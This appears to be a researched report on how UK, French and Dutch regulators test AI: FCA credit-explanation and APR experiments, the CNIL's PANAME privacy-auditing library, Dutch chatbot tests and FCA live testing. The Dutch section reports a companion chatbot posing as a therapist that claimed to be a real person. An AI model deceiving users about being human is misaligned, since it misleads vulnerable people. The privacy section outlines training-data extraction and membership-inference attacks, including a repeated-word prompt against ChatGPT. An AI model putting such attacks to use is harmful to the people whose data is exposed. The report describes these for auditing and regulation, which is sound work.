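The last three explanations revealed more about how the algorithm worked, though they often listed fewer pieces of information.

The correct answers came from the researchers' example algorithm, a decision tree that used a series of yes-or-no questions to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment. Of the five applications, one was correctly accepted, one was correctly rejected, and three were wrongly rejected.

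The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages. In one wrong rejection, the applicant's profile showed no debt collection accounts but the lender's table showed one, so participants only had to compare two numbers to spot the error. In another, the applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, but the algorithm rejected them because of a single debt collection account. Participants who saw the rule were told that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts, meaning one or more. The lender had followed its rule, so participants could only get the answer right by deciding that the rule was bad.

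In the third wrong rejection, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. This is the most debatable of the five answers, because a careful person might also have rejected an applicant who had made a late payment, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit.

The table shows the share of the baseline group that gave each answer, and the percentage-point difference for each fuller explanation.

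| Measure | Data list (baseline) | Factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong rejection: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong rejection: relied on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong rejection: ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five judgements** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |
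| Confident of being able to challenge a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

The fuller explanations made people more confident and less accurate. The group that saw the rule scored lowest overall but was the most likely to say it had enough information. If the researchers had only asked people whether an explanation was sufficient, they would have picked the least effective one.

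### How the choice of test cases changes the answer

The baseline score of 82% is the average of five very different scores: 96%, 94%, 92%, 77% and 51%. The entire drop in the overall score with fuller explanations came from the two applications where the algorithm's reasoning was at fault. On the two correct decisions, the explanations made no statistically significant difference.

The choice of test cases can reverse the advice to lenders. If the FCA had tested only the application with wrong data, two of the three fuller explanations would have beaten the baseline by two points, and the natural advice would have been to show customers which factors counted. The advice would have been the opposite with only the two cases of faulty reasoning, and the gap would have looked much larger.

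The average also depends on how common each kind of error is, and the researchers gave the five applications equal weight. The factors explanation gained two points on wrong data and lost an average of 8.5 points on the two kinds of faulty reasoning. If those two kinds were equally common, a rough calculation from the table suggests that wrong data would have to cause more than about 81% of a lender's mistaken rejections for the factors explanation to be better at exposing mistakes. That might be true of a lender with a well-tested model and messy records. The experiment did not measure how often real lenders make each kind of mistake, so it cannot identify the best explanation for any particular firm.

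Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. A shorter list may make a wrong number easier to spot, which would explain the small gain on wrong data. When people see how an algorithm decides, they may also check whether the lender followed the method and forget to ask whether the method is any good. The researchers call the first idea speculative, and they did not design the experiment to test either.

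One comparison gives better evidence for the second idea than the others do. The combined explanation and the version with the rule differed only in the rule, so the rule must have caused the drop in correct challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one factor. The comparisons with the baseline are harder to interpret, because the fuller explanations added information about the algorithm's reasoning and also removed the items it had not used. For the applicant who earned £180,000, the baseline message listed the income and the fuller ones left it out, although everyone could see it in the profile.

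Random assignment and a large sample make the differences between the groups credible. Only about 1.6% of participants dropped out, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. But every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four was better than no explanation. It also covered only one simple product, and every explanation was a table.

### What people want and what helps them

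The juries asked people what they want and the experiment measured what helps them, so a regulator can't use one in place of the other. An experiment can't settle whether a hospital should accept more wrong diagnoses so that patients can be given reasons, because that depends on what people value. Jury members vote on a description of an explanation without using it, so their votes can't show that it works.

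Still, the experiment tests part of the jurors' reasoning. Many jurors wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice so that people could challenge unfair decisions. This assumes that people who can see how a system reached a decision are better at noticing a bad one. In the FCA's credit cases, this was slightly true when the data was wrong and clearly false when the reasoning was wrong. The version with the rule was closest to the jurors' "full explanation", which let people trace the reasoning from start to finish, and participants who saw it did worst.

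Jurors also wanted explanations to help people do better next time, and the fuller versions look more useful for this. When Belton and colleagues asked which piece of information mattered most to the algorithm, 67% of the baseline group answered correctly, and the other groups scored 16 to 18 percentage points higher. The gap is unsurprising because the baseline did not include the answer, but a rejected applicant would need that information before trying again. Guidance based on these results would have to specify what an explanation is for, because the best explanation for improving an application was not the best one for challenging a decision.

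In line with the researchers' disclaimer, the FCA did not turn the result into guidance. The researchers concluded that testing explanations on customers in the relevant setting is valuable. The Consumer Duty already required such tests where appropriate, so the experiment added no new rule but gave firms a better reason to follow an existing one.

### An experiment linked to a rule

A later FCA experiment had a clearer route into policy. It did not involve AI, but it examined the similar problem of how to explain the cost of a loan. FCA rules require most credit advertisements to show a representative annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses interest and fees as a yearly cost. Sheth, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off*, tested whether people can use APRs to find the cheaper of two loans.

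Researchers randomly assigned 14,766 people to six groups, and everyone compared the same three pairs of loans. In two pairs, the loan with the lower APR cost less overall, and over 80% of the people who saw only APRs chose correctly. In the third, the loan with the lower APR ran for longer and cost more overall, and only 17% of that group chose correctly. Also showing the total amount repayable raised this share by 53 percentage points, to about 70%.

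A short explanation of how the length of a loan affects its cost was much less useful. The share of people who could define an APR rose by seven percentage points, but people were no better at finding the cheaper loan in any of the three pairs. As with the credit decisions, knowing more about the method did not lead to better judgements.

The results again depended on the test case. One group saw an APR for one loan and amounts in pounds for the other, as might happen if each lender could choose its own measure. Correct answers fell by 40 points for the first pair of loans and 15 for the second, but rose by 31 for the third, where APRs were misleading. Here Sheth and colleagues had reason to give the first two pairs more weight, because they considered those pairs more typical of everyday borrowing.

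About a quarter of the people who started this experiment did not finish, and the researchers analysed only those who did. If some versions led more people to drop out than others, the groups may no longer have been comparable. The earlier experiment avoided this weakness.

Sheth and colleagues included almost the same disclaimer as Belton and colleagues, that their findings set no expectations for firms. But they also wrote that the findings had informed an FCA discussion paper published the same day, 29 April 2026. The disclaimer means only that firms need not act on the research, so the FCA can still use it. In this case the FCA had a rule to reconsider and a review already under way, whereas it had no such rule on explaining AI.

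The experiment did not start the review, which the law firm Freshfields traces to a call for input in July 2024 and to industry concerns about the "length, complexity and prescriptive nature" of the FCA's rules on credit advertising. In *CP26/15* (2026), the FCA proposes to remove rules that it considers outdated or too prescriptive. It also asks for views on better ways to show the cost of credit, which is the part the experiment informed.

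Sheth and colleagues suggest there may be value in keeping a standard measure such as the APR and letting lenders add other information. They tested extra information alongside APRs but did not test a standard replacement, so they have no evidence on whether abolishing APRs would help or harm borrowers.

Respondents to the FCA disagreed about how much freedom lenders should have. UK Finance, which represents banks, welcomed the FCA's openness to other ways of showing costs. The Centre for Responsible Credit's *Response to CP26/15* warned against weakening the APR rules, including the requirement that at least 51% of borrowers can expect the advertised rate or a better one. The experiment partly supports both views, since showing the total amount repayable helped people but a mixture of measures usually confused them.

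The discussion closed on 17 June 2026, and UK Finance described it as a step towards a future consultation. The FCA notes in the full consultation document, *CONC 3* (2026), that if it changes the APR rules, it will have to publish an account of the responses it received and how it dealt with them. Outsiders could then compare the old rule, the experiment and the new rule, which they cannot do for the explanation of AI decisions.

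## What do data protection authorities find when they test AI systems themselves?

Some questions in data protection law depend on facts about the AI system itself. In 2024, for example, developers and the ICO disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, data protection law covers the model as well as its training data. Anyone who shares or uses the model may then have legal duties, and people may have rights over what it retains about them.

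France's CNIL has worked with other public bodies on software that helps answer this question. Its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tested chatbots by using them much as a customer would.

### When a model contains personal data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they capture patterns in the training data. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call from the CNIL and its partners for organisations to try out the software, gives the example of a model trained on faces. The model should learn what human faces have in common, so that it can recognise faces it has never seen. If it is too complex, or trains for too long on too little data, it may also learn the exact face of individual number 4589. This is memorisation, in which a model retains particular items from its training data that someone can detect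 or extract.

An attacker can reconstruct a face that a model has memorised by starting with an image of random grey pixels, asking the model how likely it is that the image shows a certain person, and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise that probability. The result is often blurred but recognisable. So the developers who disagreed with the ICO were right only in the narrow sense that a memorised face is not a file someone could open. Text generators can be easier to exploit. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that getting ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce data.

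In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI models. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so the opinion explains when a model counts as anonymous. A model designed to produce information about people in its training data is not anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify those people from its parameters or extract their data by querying it. National authorities decide case by case whether a model meets this test.

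A developer who claims that a model falls outside the GDPR usually has to show that it resists attempts to recover personal data. A month after the opinion, Bellet (2025), of the French national institute for research in digital science (Inria), concluded in the talk *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* that models trained on personal data cannot in general count as anonymous. The legal status of a model now depends on test results, so someone has to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

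### How a membership test works

The most basic privacy test is to check whether a given record was in the training data. The answer alone can be harmful if the data came from a dating app or a register of psychiatric patients.

The test relies on models tending to behave differently on records they were trained on. For example, a model that estimates from a medical file whether a patient is ill might give a less certain estimate for an unfamiliar file but be 99.8% confident about one from its training data. A tester can choose a cut-off and flag every record where the model's confidence exceeds it as likely training data. A more advanced version uses shadow models, which the tester trains on data they control. The tester observes how these models treat records they were and were not trained on, then trains another model to recognise the difference.

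To measure how well the test works, the tester needs records known to be in the training data and comparable records known not to be. Suppose there are 1,000 of each. The table compares two hypothetical tests.

| Result | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records flagged, out of 1,000 | 100 | 550 |
| Other records flagged, out of 1,000 | 1 | 450 |
| Correct answers over all 2,000 records | 55% | 55% |
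| Flags that are correct | 99% | 55% |

Test A correctly flags 100 training records and correctly leaves 999 records from outside the training data unflagged, which is 1,099 correct answers out of 2,000, or about 55%. Random guessing would score 50%, so a developer who reported only overall accuracy could say that the test barely beat chance. But 100 of Test A's 101 flags are right, so an attacker could be almost certain that anyone it flags was in the training data. Test B has the same overall accuracy, but an attacker could not put much trust in any of its individual flags.

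The legal answer can therefore depend on the choice of measure. An average over everyone can hide a minority who are easy to identify, probably people with unusual records, because models tend to memorise those first. The CNIL requires the likelihood of identifying people to be "insignificant", but that standard does not specify which of the two percentages counts.

The 99% figure assumes that half the records an attacker checks were in the training data. If only 1,000 of 100,000 people checked were in the data, Test A would flag about 100 of those 1,000 and about 99 of the others, so only about half the flags would be right. The false-flag rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from a single false flag. If the true rate were three in 1,000 instead of one, a test with 1,000 outside records (ones not in the training data) would still produce one false flag or none about a fifth of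 the time. At that higher rate, only about a quarter of the flags among the 100,000 people would be right. A serious test needs many more outside records than the example has.

The outside records used for comparison must also resemble the training data. If they were all newer, for example, the test result might reflect the difference in date rather than memorisation. Good comparison records can be hard to find. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) generates artificial ones instead, but its method still needs part of the real training data. Even with good software, a regulator that wants to check a company's model this way must therefore get data from the company, either with its cooperation or by using legal powers.

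An attacker might look for more than membership. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a person's record, such as their age, sex and postcode, and tries different values for the missing part, such as income, until the model's output is unusually confident. In reconstruction, as with the grey pixels, the attacker tries to recover the original data. A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

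### The French guidance came before the tool

The CNIL launched the PANAME project (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) on 26 June 2025. According to the launch notice, *PANAME* (2025), researchers had published many privacy attacks over the previous decade, but companies struggled to use them because the literature was scattered, much of the code was experimental, and there was no agreed standard for writing the tests. PANAME would collect tests in one software library, at least partly open source, within 18 months.

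Four public partners divided the work. PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, would do most of the programming. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would contribute its knowledge of attacks on computer systems. IPoP, a privacy research project within a national cybersecurity programme led by Inria, would provide scientific leadership. The CNIL would steer the project and supply the legal framework. With these partners, the CNIL did not have to hire its own full team of specialists or rely on an AI company for its tools.

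On 22 July 2025, the CNIL published its guidance on the legal status of models. The guidance drew on a consultation that the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) dates to June 2024. In the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the CNIL asks every developer who trains a model on personal data to assess whether the GDPR applies to the model. Developers who conclude that it does not must be able to show the CNIL their reasons, in most cases with the results of attack tests.

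A developer first looks for signs that a model may have memorised personal data. They include:

- names, faces, addresses or other identifying details in the training data;
- rare or duplicated records;
- a large number of parameters for the amount of data;
- personal data in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task;
- successful published attacks on similar models.

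One sign may be enough to require a test, but the absence of any signs proves nothing. Similarly, a quick prompt shows memorisation if it makes a model reproduce its training data, but doesn't rule it out if it fails.

In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts the risk of lung cancer from pollution, and some districts have few patients in the data. An attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether a particular patient from one of those districts has cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records sufficient reason to test the model. In another example, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If few homes own a certain appliance, the model's high confidence about one of those homes could reveal that the household took part in the study.

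The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. If an easy attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that all the training data is equally exposed, or keep testing to find out which data is exposed. For example, a hospital might train a language model on public text and then fine-tune it on medical reports. Simple queries may recover some public text, but the hospital needs harder tests to learn whether anyone could recover the reports, which are confidential and need stronger safeguards.

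A developer can also put a model that contains personal data inside a system that protects the data, for example by filtering outputs and blocking direct access to the model. The use of the system may then fall outside the GDPR. The CNIL requires attack tests in every such case, so developers cannot simply assert that their filters work, as some did in the ICO's consultation.

Because a model's status can change as attacks improve, the CNIL recommends that developers regularly repeat the analysis. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL may order it to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound but an unforeseeable new attack later proved it wrong.

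The CNIL's *AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, describes PANAME as a way of putting the recommendations into practice. The guidance rests on the EDPB's opinion, published research and the consultation. The order of events rules out the possibility that the CNIL based it on memorisation measurements from its own tool. The legal standard created the need for the tool, and developers had to meet that standard without it for more than 16 months.

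### Who tested the tool

The call for outside testers opened on 26 February 2026 and had two closing dates, 28 March and 9 April. Any public or private organisation established in the EU could apply. The work was unpaid, but participants could check their own models and influence the tool before its release. The application form covered the type of model and data, the attacks the applicant wanted to try, the available computing power, and whether the applicant could supply shadow models.

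The partners introduced the software at a workshop at the CNIL on 13 April 2026. They planned a first round of tests with all the participants they had accepted and then, if useful, a deeper round with the most active ones.

Attacking a model to extract personal data can itself count as processing personal data. The CNIL and its partners told participants that the tests could qualify as scientific research, which makes it easier to reuse data lawfully. Each participant remained legally responsible for its own tests, had to work in a secure environment, and was not allowed to base decisions about individuals on the results.

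Having volunteer companies test their own models suited software development, because they could find out whether the library worked with their systems without handing over the models. It was much less suited to measuring how common memorisation is, because the companies chose which models to test and ran the tests themselves. A company that suspected a model of leaking personal data had little reason to include it.

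The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026. *Data Governance Signal's CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about 30 volunteer companies had tried it. The library covers five steps: connecting to a model, preparing the data, running the attacks, measuring risk and producing a report. It offers membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks, both for testers who can see inside the model and for those who can only query it.

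The partners warn that a clean result cannot rule out a leak. The library can only run the attacks it contains, whereas recovered data shows that at least one attack works. PANAME can therefore show more firmly that a model is not anonymous than that it is, although developers who want their models to fall outside the GDPR need to show that they are anonymous. A standard set of tests might also tempt developers to protect models against those attacks alone. The partners plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027, and the challenge could expose such weaknesses if outsiders try attacks the library lacks.

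The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists PANAME in a chapter on regulating AI and supporting innovation, alongside a sandbox for public services. The tool serves both aims by making compliance cheaper and giving the regulator a common method for judging a company's evidence. It could still lead to changes in the guidance, because the CNIL has said that its list of warning signs may change as scientific understanding improves. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the CNIL also planned to clarify how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous. Outsiders have no evidence so far that PANAME has influenced the guidance, but a revision that cites its results would provide it.

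### Tracing models and studying explanations

A problem found by testing one model may also exist in hundreds of models derived from it. Developers can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. The new versions may retain personal data that the original memorised.

The CNIL released a tool called Genmod in November 2025 to trace the family trees of AI models. Users can look up a model's ancestors and descendants to find others that may have retained the same data. This could help people who want their data erased, since a request to the original developer doesn't affect copies that others have modified. The CNIL's *AI* (2026), a notice about the August 2026 update, reports that the tool now rebuilds its database weekly from public information on Hugging Face, a platform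 for sharing models. Genmod shows where memorised data might remain, but someone still has to test each descendant, because later training may have weakened the memory. Its records are also only as complete as the public information about each model.

The CNIL has also studied explanations of AI decisions, the subject of the ICO's juries and the FCA's experiment. It began the work in summer 2024 with researchers from Sciences Po, a social science university, and CREST, a centre for economics and statistics. The team combines mathematical analysis of explanation techniques with quantitative and qualitative social science. In July 2025 the CNIL said it would soon publish the first findings on the website of its digital innovation laboratory. It expected the work to give firms more legal certainty.

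### What the Dutch authority found in companion chatbots

The AP enforces data protection law and coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. In the fourth edition of its twice-yearly report on AI risks, published in February 2025, it rated the country's progress on detecting AI incidents as insufficient. Product tests can partly make up for this, because the regulator can look for harmful behaviour before anyone reports it.

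For that edition, the AP tested nine popular chatbot apps that offered friendship or help with mental health. People downloaded chatbots of all kinds 630 million times worldwide between January and August 2024. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *In het kort* (2025), a summary of the report, the AP tested whether the apps were transparent and consistent, how they reacted to mental health problems, and what they did in a crisis.

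In its crisis tests, the AP distinguished between a user who hints at a crisis in words, one who implies an action, and one who is explicit. It recorded whether the chatbot referred each user to official sources of help, which the chatbots hardly ever did. In a conversation on 21 October 2024, a companion app playing a therapist denied being a chatbot and claimed to be a "100% real live person".

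Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025) adds that the apps gave worse answers in Dutch than in English and sometimes responded dangerously when users described mental health problems. The AP also warned that features designed to keep users online could make the apps addictive. Testing the chatbots' answers can show that such features exist, but researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether people become dependent.

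The results on transparency and referral are fairly convincing because the desired behaviour is clear. A therapy app should not pretend to be human, and it should direct a person in crisis to help. One recorded conversation is enough to prove that an app can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes repeated tests, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. A yes or no for each app can hide that variation. Results from nine popular apps are also weak evidence about the rest of the market, though popular apps matter more because more people use them.

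IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025) reports that the AP did not name the apps. This spared individual companies from being judged on a small test, but it also kept users from avoiding the worst apps and outside researchers from repeating the test on the same products. Companies had less reason to fix problems, since the public could not tell which had failed.

The EU had already adopted the most relevant rule, the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, shortly before the AP published its report. The findings could help an authority enforce the ban, but the Netherlands had not yet decided which authority would do so. Late that year, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it was still preparing its arrangements for supervising the Act.

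On 23 April 2025, a parliamentary committee asked for a formal government response to the AP's report. The state secretary replied on 21 August in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), thanking the AP for its insight into the risks. The report therefore reached ministers, but that is a much weaker result than a change in the rules.

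### Voting advice and what came next

In October 2025 the AP tested chatbots as a source of voting advice ahead of the parliamentary election on 29 October. NL Times reported on 21 October that the AP found their advice unreliable and biased. The chatbots too often recommended the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GL-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour.

The most useful way to judge whether chatbots recommend a party too often is to compare their advice with the party that best matches the views each test user expresses. If a chatbot tells a user with typical Christian Democrat views to vote for the PVV, the advice is wrong however well the PVV is polling. Expecting equal shares for every party would be a poor standard because voters' views are not evenly spread. Opinion polls would be little better, since the people who ask a chatbot may differ from the electorate. Comparing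 advice with users' views still depends on how the tester matches views to parties, and on whether real voters phrase their questions as the test users do.

The two parties are on opposite sides of Dutch politics, so the bias was not simply towards the left or the right. The chatbots may have steered people towards the best-known party on each side. Testing the answers alone could not confirm this, because it would not show what in the chatbots' training data or design had produced the pattern.

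The authority could not have changed a rule in the eight days left before the vote, but it could warn voters. Publishing a warning is often the fastest way for a regulator to act on a product test, and it requires no new legal power. It also requires less certainty than a fine, since voters who switch to another source of advice lose little if the warning turns out to be exaggerated.

The AP moved most clearly from evidence towards guidance on a third kind of chatbot, those used for customer service. It worked with the ACM, the Dutch regulator for consumers and markets, which had seen a rapid increase in complaints. According to SpaceDaily, the AP was concerned that customers often could not tell whether they were talking to a person, and that an unhelpful chatbot might pass them to another chatbot. The AP wanted companies to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot and warned that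 regulators would look into stricter rules.

The two regulators then invited people and organisations to send in their experiences by 17 May 2026, to help them write guidelines for businesses and public bodies. The earlier test may have made the AP more alert to the problem, since the companion app that claimed to be human was a more serious case of it. But the regulators based their case on complaints, the ACM's own research and the call for views, and the guidelines concern customer service, not companionship or therapy.

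## What do financial regulators learn from supervising live tests of AI?

The Dutch chatbot tests show how an outsider can find faults in an app, but they reveal much less about how the company runs it, including who approved the system, how staff check its answers, and whether anyone notices when it gets worse. Financial regulators have tried to learn this by supervising products while firms use them with real customers. The FCA has done so through its regulatory sandbox since 2016, and since October 2025 through AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms ready to put an AI system into use.

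### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA designed the sandbox mainly for start-ups. A company needs authorisation to offer most financial services, and getting it takes time and money. A start-up could spend much of its funding on a licence before learning whether anyone wanted its product, so the FCA let start-ups test their products on a small scale first.

To enter the sandbox, a firm had to meet five criteria. Its product had to fall within UK financial regulation, be genuinely new and offer consumers some benefit. The firm also had to need the sandbox, for instance because the product did not fit easily under existing rules, and it had to be ready to test.

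The firm and the FCA then agreed a plan that set the number of customers, the length of the test (usually no more than six months), the measures of success and the safeguards. An FCA case officer helped each firm design its test and followed its progress. A firm without a licence could get a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. The FCA could also explain how a rule applied to the product or waive one of its own rules, but it could not waive an Act of Parliament. Some firms that tested automated investment advice had a qualified adviser review the algorithm's recommendations.

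Each firm planned its exit in advance so that customers would not lose out if the test stopped early. After the test, it sent the FCA a final report and decided whether to launch. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the regulator received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test.

Firms must need the sandbox to enter it, which favours products that strain the existing rules. Case officers are therefore likely to find out where a rule is unclear or fits badly, but they see few ordinary products. Most of what they learn stays inside the regulator unless the FCA publishes it.

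### What the funding study measured

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, is the main quantitative study of the sandbox. It examines whether entering the sandbox helped financial technology companies raise money. The FCA picked firms that looked promising, and investors might have backed those anyway, so simply comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox would mislead. Because the FCA admitted firms in cohorts at different times, the researchers could instead compare the change in a firm's funding after it entered with the funding of firms that were not in the sandbox at that point.

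Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers' explanation is that the sandbox made it easier for investors to judge firms, because the regulator had already examined them, and reduced the firms' regulatory expenses and uncertainty.

Staggered entry does not remove every bias. A company might apply to the sandbox just as it prepares to look for investors, in which case it would probably have raised more money soon afterwards even without the FCA's help.

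The larger limitation is that all these outcomes concern the firms. A lending app might attract investors because it makes money from people who cannot afford its loans, and that investment would count as a success in the study. Funding data cannot show whether the sandbox improved regulation. To find that out, researchers would have to trace changes in the rules to particular tests and then follow what happened to customers.

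### What firms wanted from live testing

In April 2025 the FCA published an engagement paper proposing to support firms as they put AI systems into live use. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* traces the idea to the AI Sprint, an earlier FCA event on AI in finance. The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, only 15 of them from firms it regulates. The other 52 came from organisations such as consultancies, AI specialists, universities, trade associations and large technology providers.

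The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports respondents' views without adopting them. Respondents welcomed the scheme, but that is weak evidence of demand among banks, since consultancies and AI companies might expect it to bring them business. The obstacles they described are more informative. They said many firms had built AI prototypes that worked technically but then stalled, partly because of doubts about regulation. Some respondents said senior managers feared personal consequences because it was unclear what "reasonable steps" the Senior Managers Regime required of them for AI.

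Technical teams did not know what score to aim for. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether a system needed 95%, and whether it had to match a human or do much better. For example, an AI system that sorted 10,000 complaints a month would make 1,000 mistakes at 90% accuracy and 500 at 95%. A live test could count those mistakes and identify the customers they affected, but someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

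Live testing is better suited to data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually becomes different from the data it learned from. A complaints tool might score well before launch and then do worse when the bank introduces a new kind of account, because customers raise problems that weren't in the tool's training data. A laboratory test run before launch would miss this. By watching the system in use, the FCA could learn how quickly the bank notices and how it responds.

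Respondents struggled to find out how models from outside suppliers worked, as did the firms that later wrote to the Mills Review. Suppliers might not disclose known biases or margins of error. Some respondents said that firms therefore relied on models they had built themselves. A few suggested that the tests should explore what a firm must do when its supplier will not provide this information.

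Respondents also asked the FCA for "regulatory comfort", meaning some assurance, perhaps through individual guidance, that would make it less risky to launch a new system. They wanted the FCA to keep the tests separate from its supervision of firms as well. Separation would probably make firms more candid, since few would volunteer a flawed system to staff who might then investigate them, but it could also stop the FCA from acting on what it sees. Individual guidance has a drawback too, because participants get it straight away while their competitors learn only what the FCA later publishes. The FCA committed to publishing an evaluation report when the tests ended.

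### The two cohorts

The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms, and was prepared to take more depending on the range of uses applicants proposed and how well those applicants represented the industry. Each firm brings a particular AI system and gets regulatory advice from FCA specialists and technical help from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* lists governance, evaluation methods and live monitoring among the subjects the tests examine.

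The FCA expected the process to take about 12 months. It announced the second cohort at UK FinTech Week (FCA, 2026), and the table compares the two cohorts.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9 July to 15 September 2025 | 19 January to 24 March 2026 |
| Planned start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Named firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
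| Examples of uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, spending and saving decisions, complaints | Support for investors, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

The two cohorts include 14 different firms, with Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, taking part in both. Several are large and long established, unlike the start-ups that the original sandbox was meant to help. NatWest and Barclays do not need a temporary licence to find out whether customers want a product, but they lack confidence about how the rules apply, according to responses to the engagement paper.

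The second cohort included more uses of AI that customers never deal with directly, such as detecting money laundering, where a mistake might freeze an innocent person's account or let a criminal's payment through. The range of uses should help the FCA notice different kinds of problem, but with so few firms it will usually have only one or two examples of each use.

Tests inside individual firms cannot answer some important questions. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes the Bank of England's concern about AI agents that trade in financial markets. If many agents reacted to the same event in the same way, known as herding, they could worsen a market fall, even if each firm's agent had behaved sensibly in its own test. The Bank is therefore working with other countries' authorities on simulations in which researchers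 can observe many agents together.

Live testing also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA has studied through surveys, including the one for the Mills Review. In another survey, on 24 July 2026, it questioned 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were thinking of investing. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information produced by AI was regulated. In October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked chatbot providers to add clear disclaimers to financial answers.

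### What the FCA published in October 2026

*AI in financial services*, which the FCA published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement in how firms use AI. It draws on supervisory work, engagement with industry, and the AI Lab, the FCA's programme to support firms experimenting with AI. The lab includes AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can try out ideas with datasets, software and computing power before they have a system to launch.

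The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a briefing that appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three areas of focus:

- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers;
- governance and accountability;
- operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails.

The examples cover topics such as checking results across groups of customers, deciding who is responsible for a system, and preparing for disruption. They also make clear that a firm remains responsible for AI services it buys from others. EconoTimes notes that the examples introduce no new requirements. The FCA had already told the Prime Minister that it would rely on its existing frameworks and avoid additional regulations for AI. So even a surprising result from a live test was unlikely to lead to a new rule, and could realistically change only the advice on how to follow existing ones.

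In its summary, the FCA credits its sources together, so numbers, dates and subjects give the best clues to what each one contributed.

The FCA seems to have found AI failings mainly through supervision and general contact with industry. Two days after the publication, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings about failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 financial companies. At most 14 of those companies could have been in the live tests, so the FCA must have found the failings at more than 186 others in some other way.

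Firms also contributed through the AI Input Zone, an online survey in which the FCA asked for examples of good and poor practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the responses to inform the publication directly. In June, Henrike Mueller, who leads AI Live Testing, wrote that the publication needed "to be grounded in the latest examples of industry practices" (FOW, 2026). The FCA was then discussing with firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and treat vulnerable customers. These subjects could all have come up in a live test, but the FCA was also asking about them elsewhere.

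Firms have good reason to describe their successes in a survey and little reason to report their failures. Judging by these incentives, the FCA is more likely to have found examples of poor practice through supervision and examples of good practice through the survey and its AI Lab, though individual examples may have come from more than one source.

The timing further limits how much the live tests could have shaped the FCA's examples. When the FCA published them, it had worked with the first cohort for nearly a year and the second for about six months, but it had not published an overall assessment of either. The second cohort was due to finish testing at the end of 2026, and the evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027.

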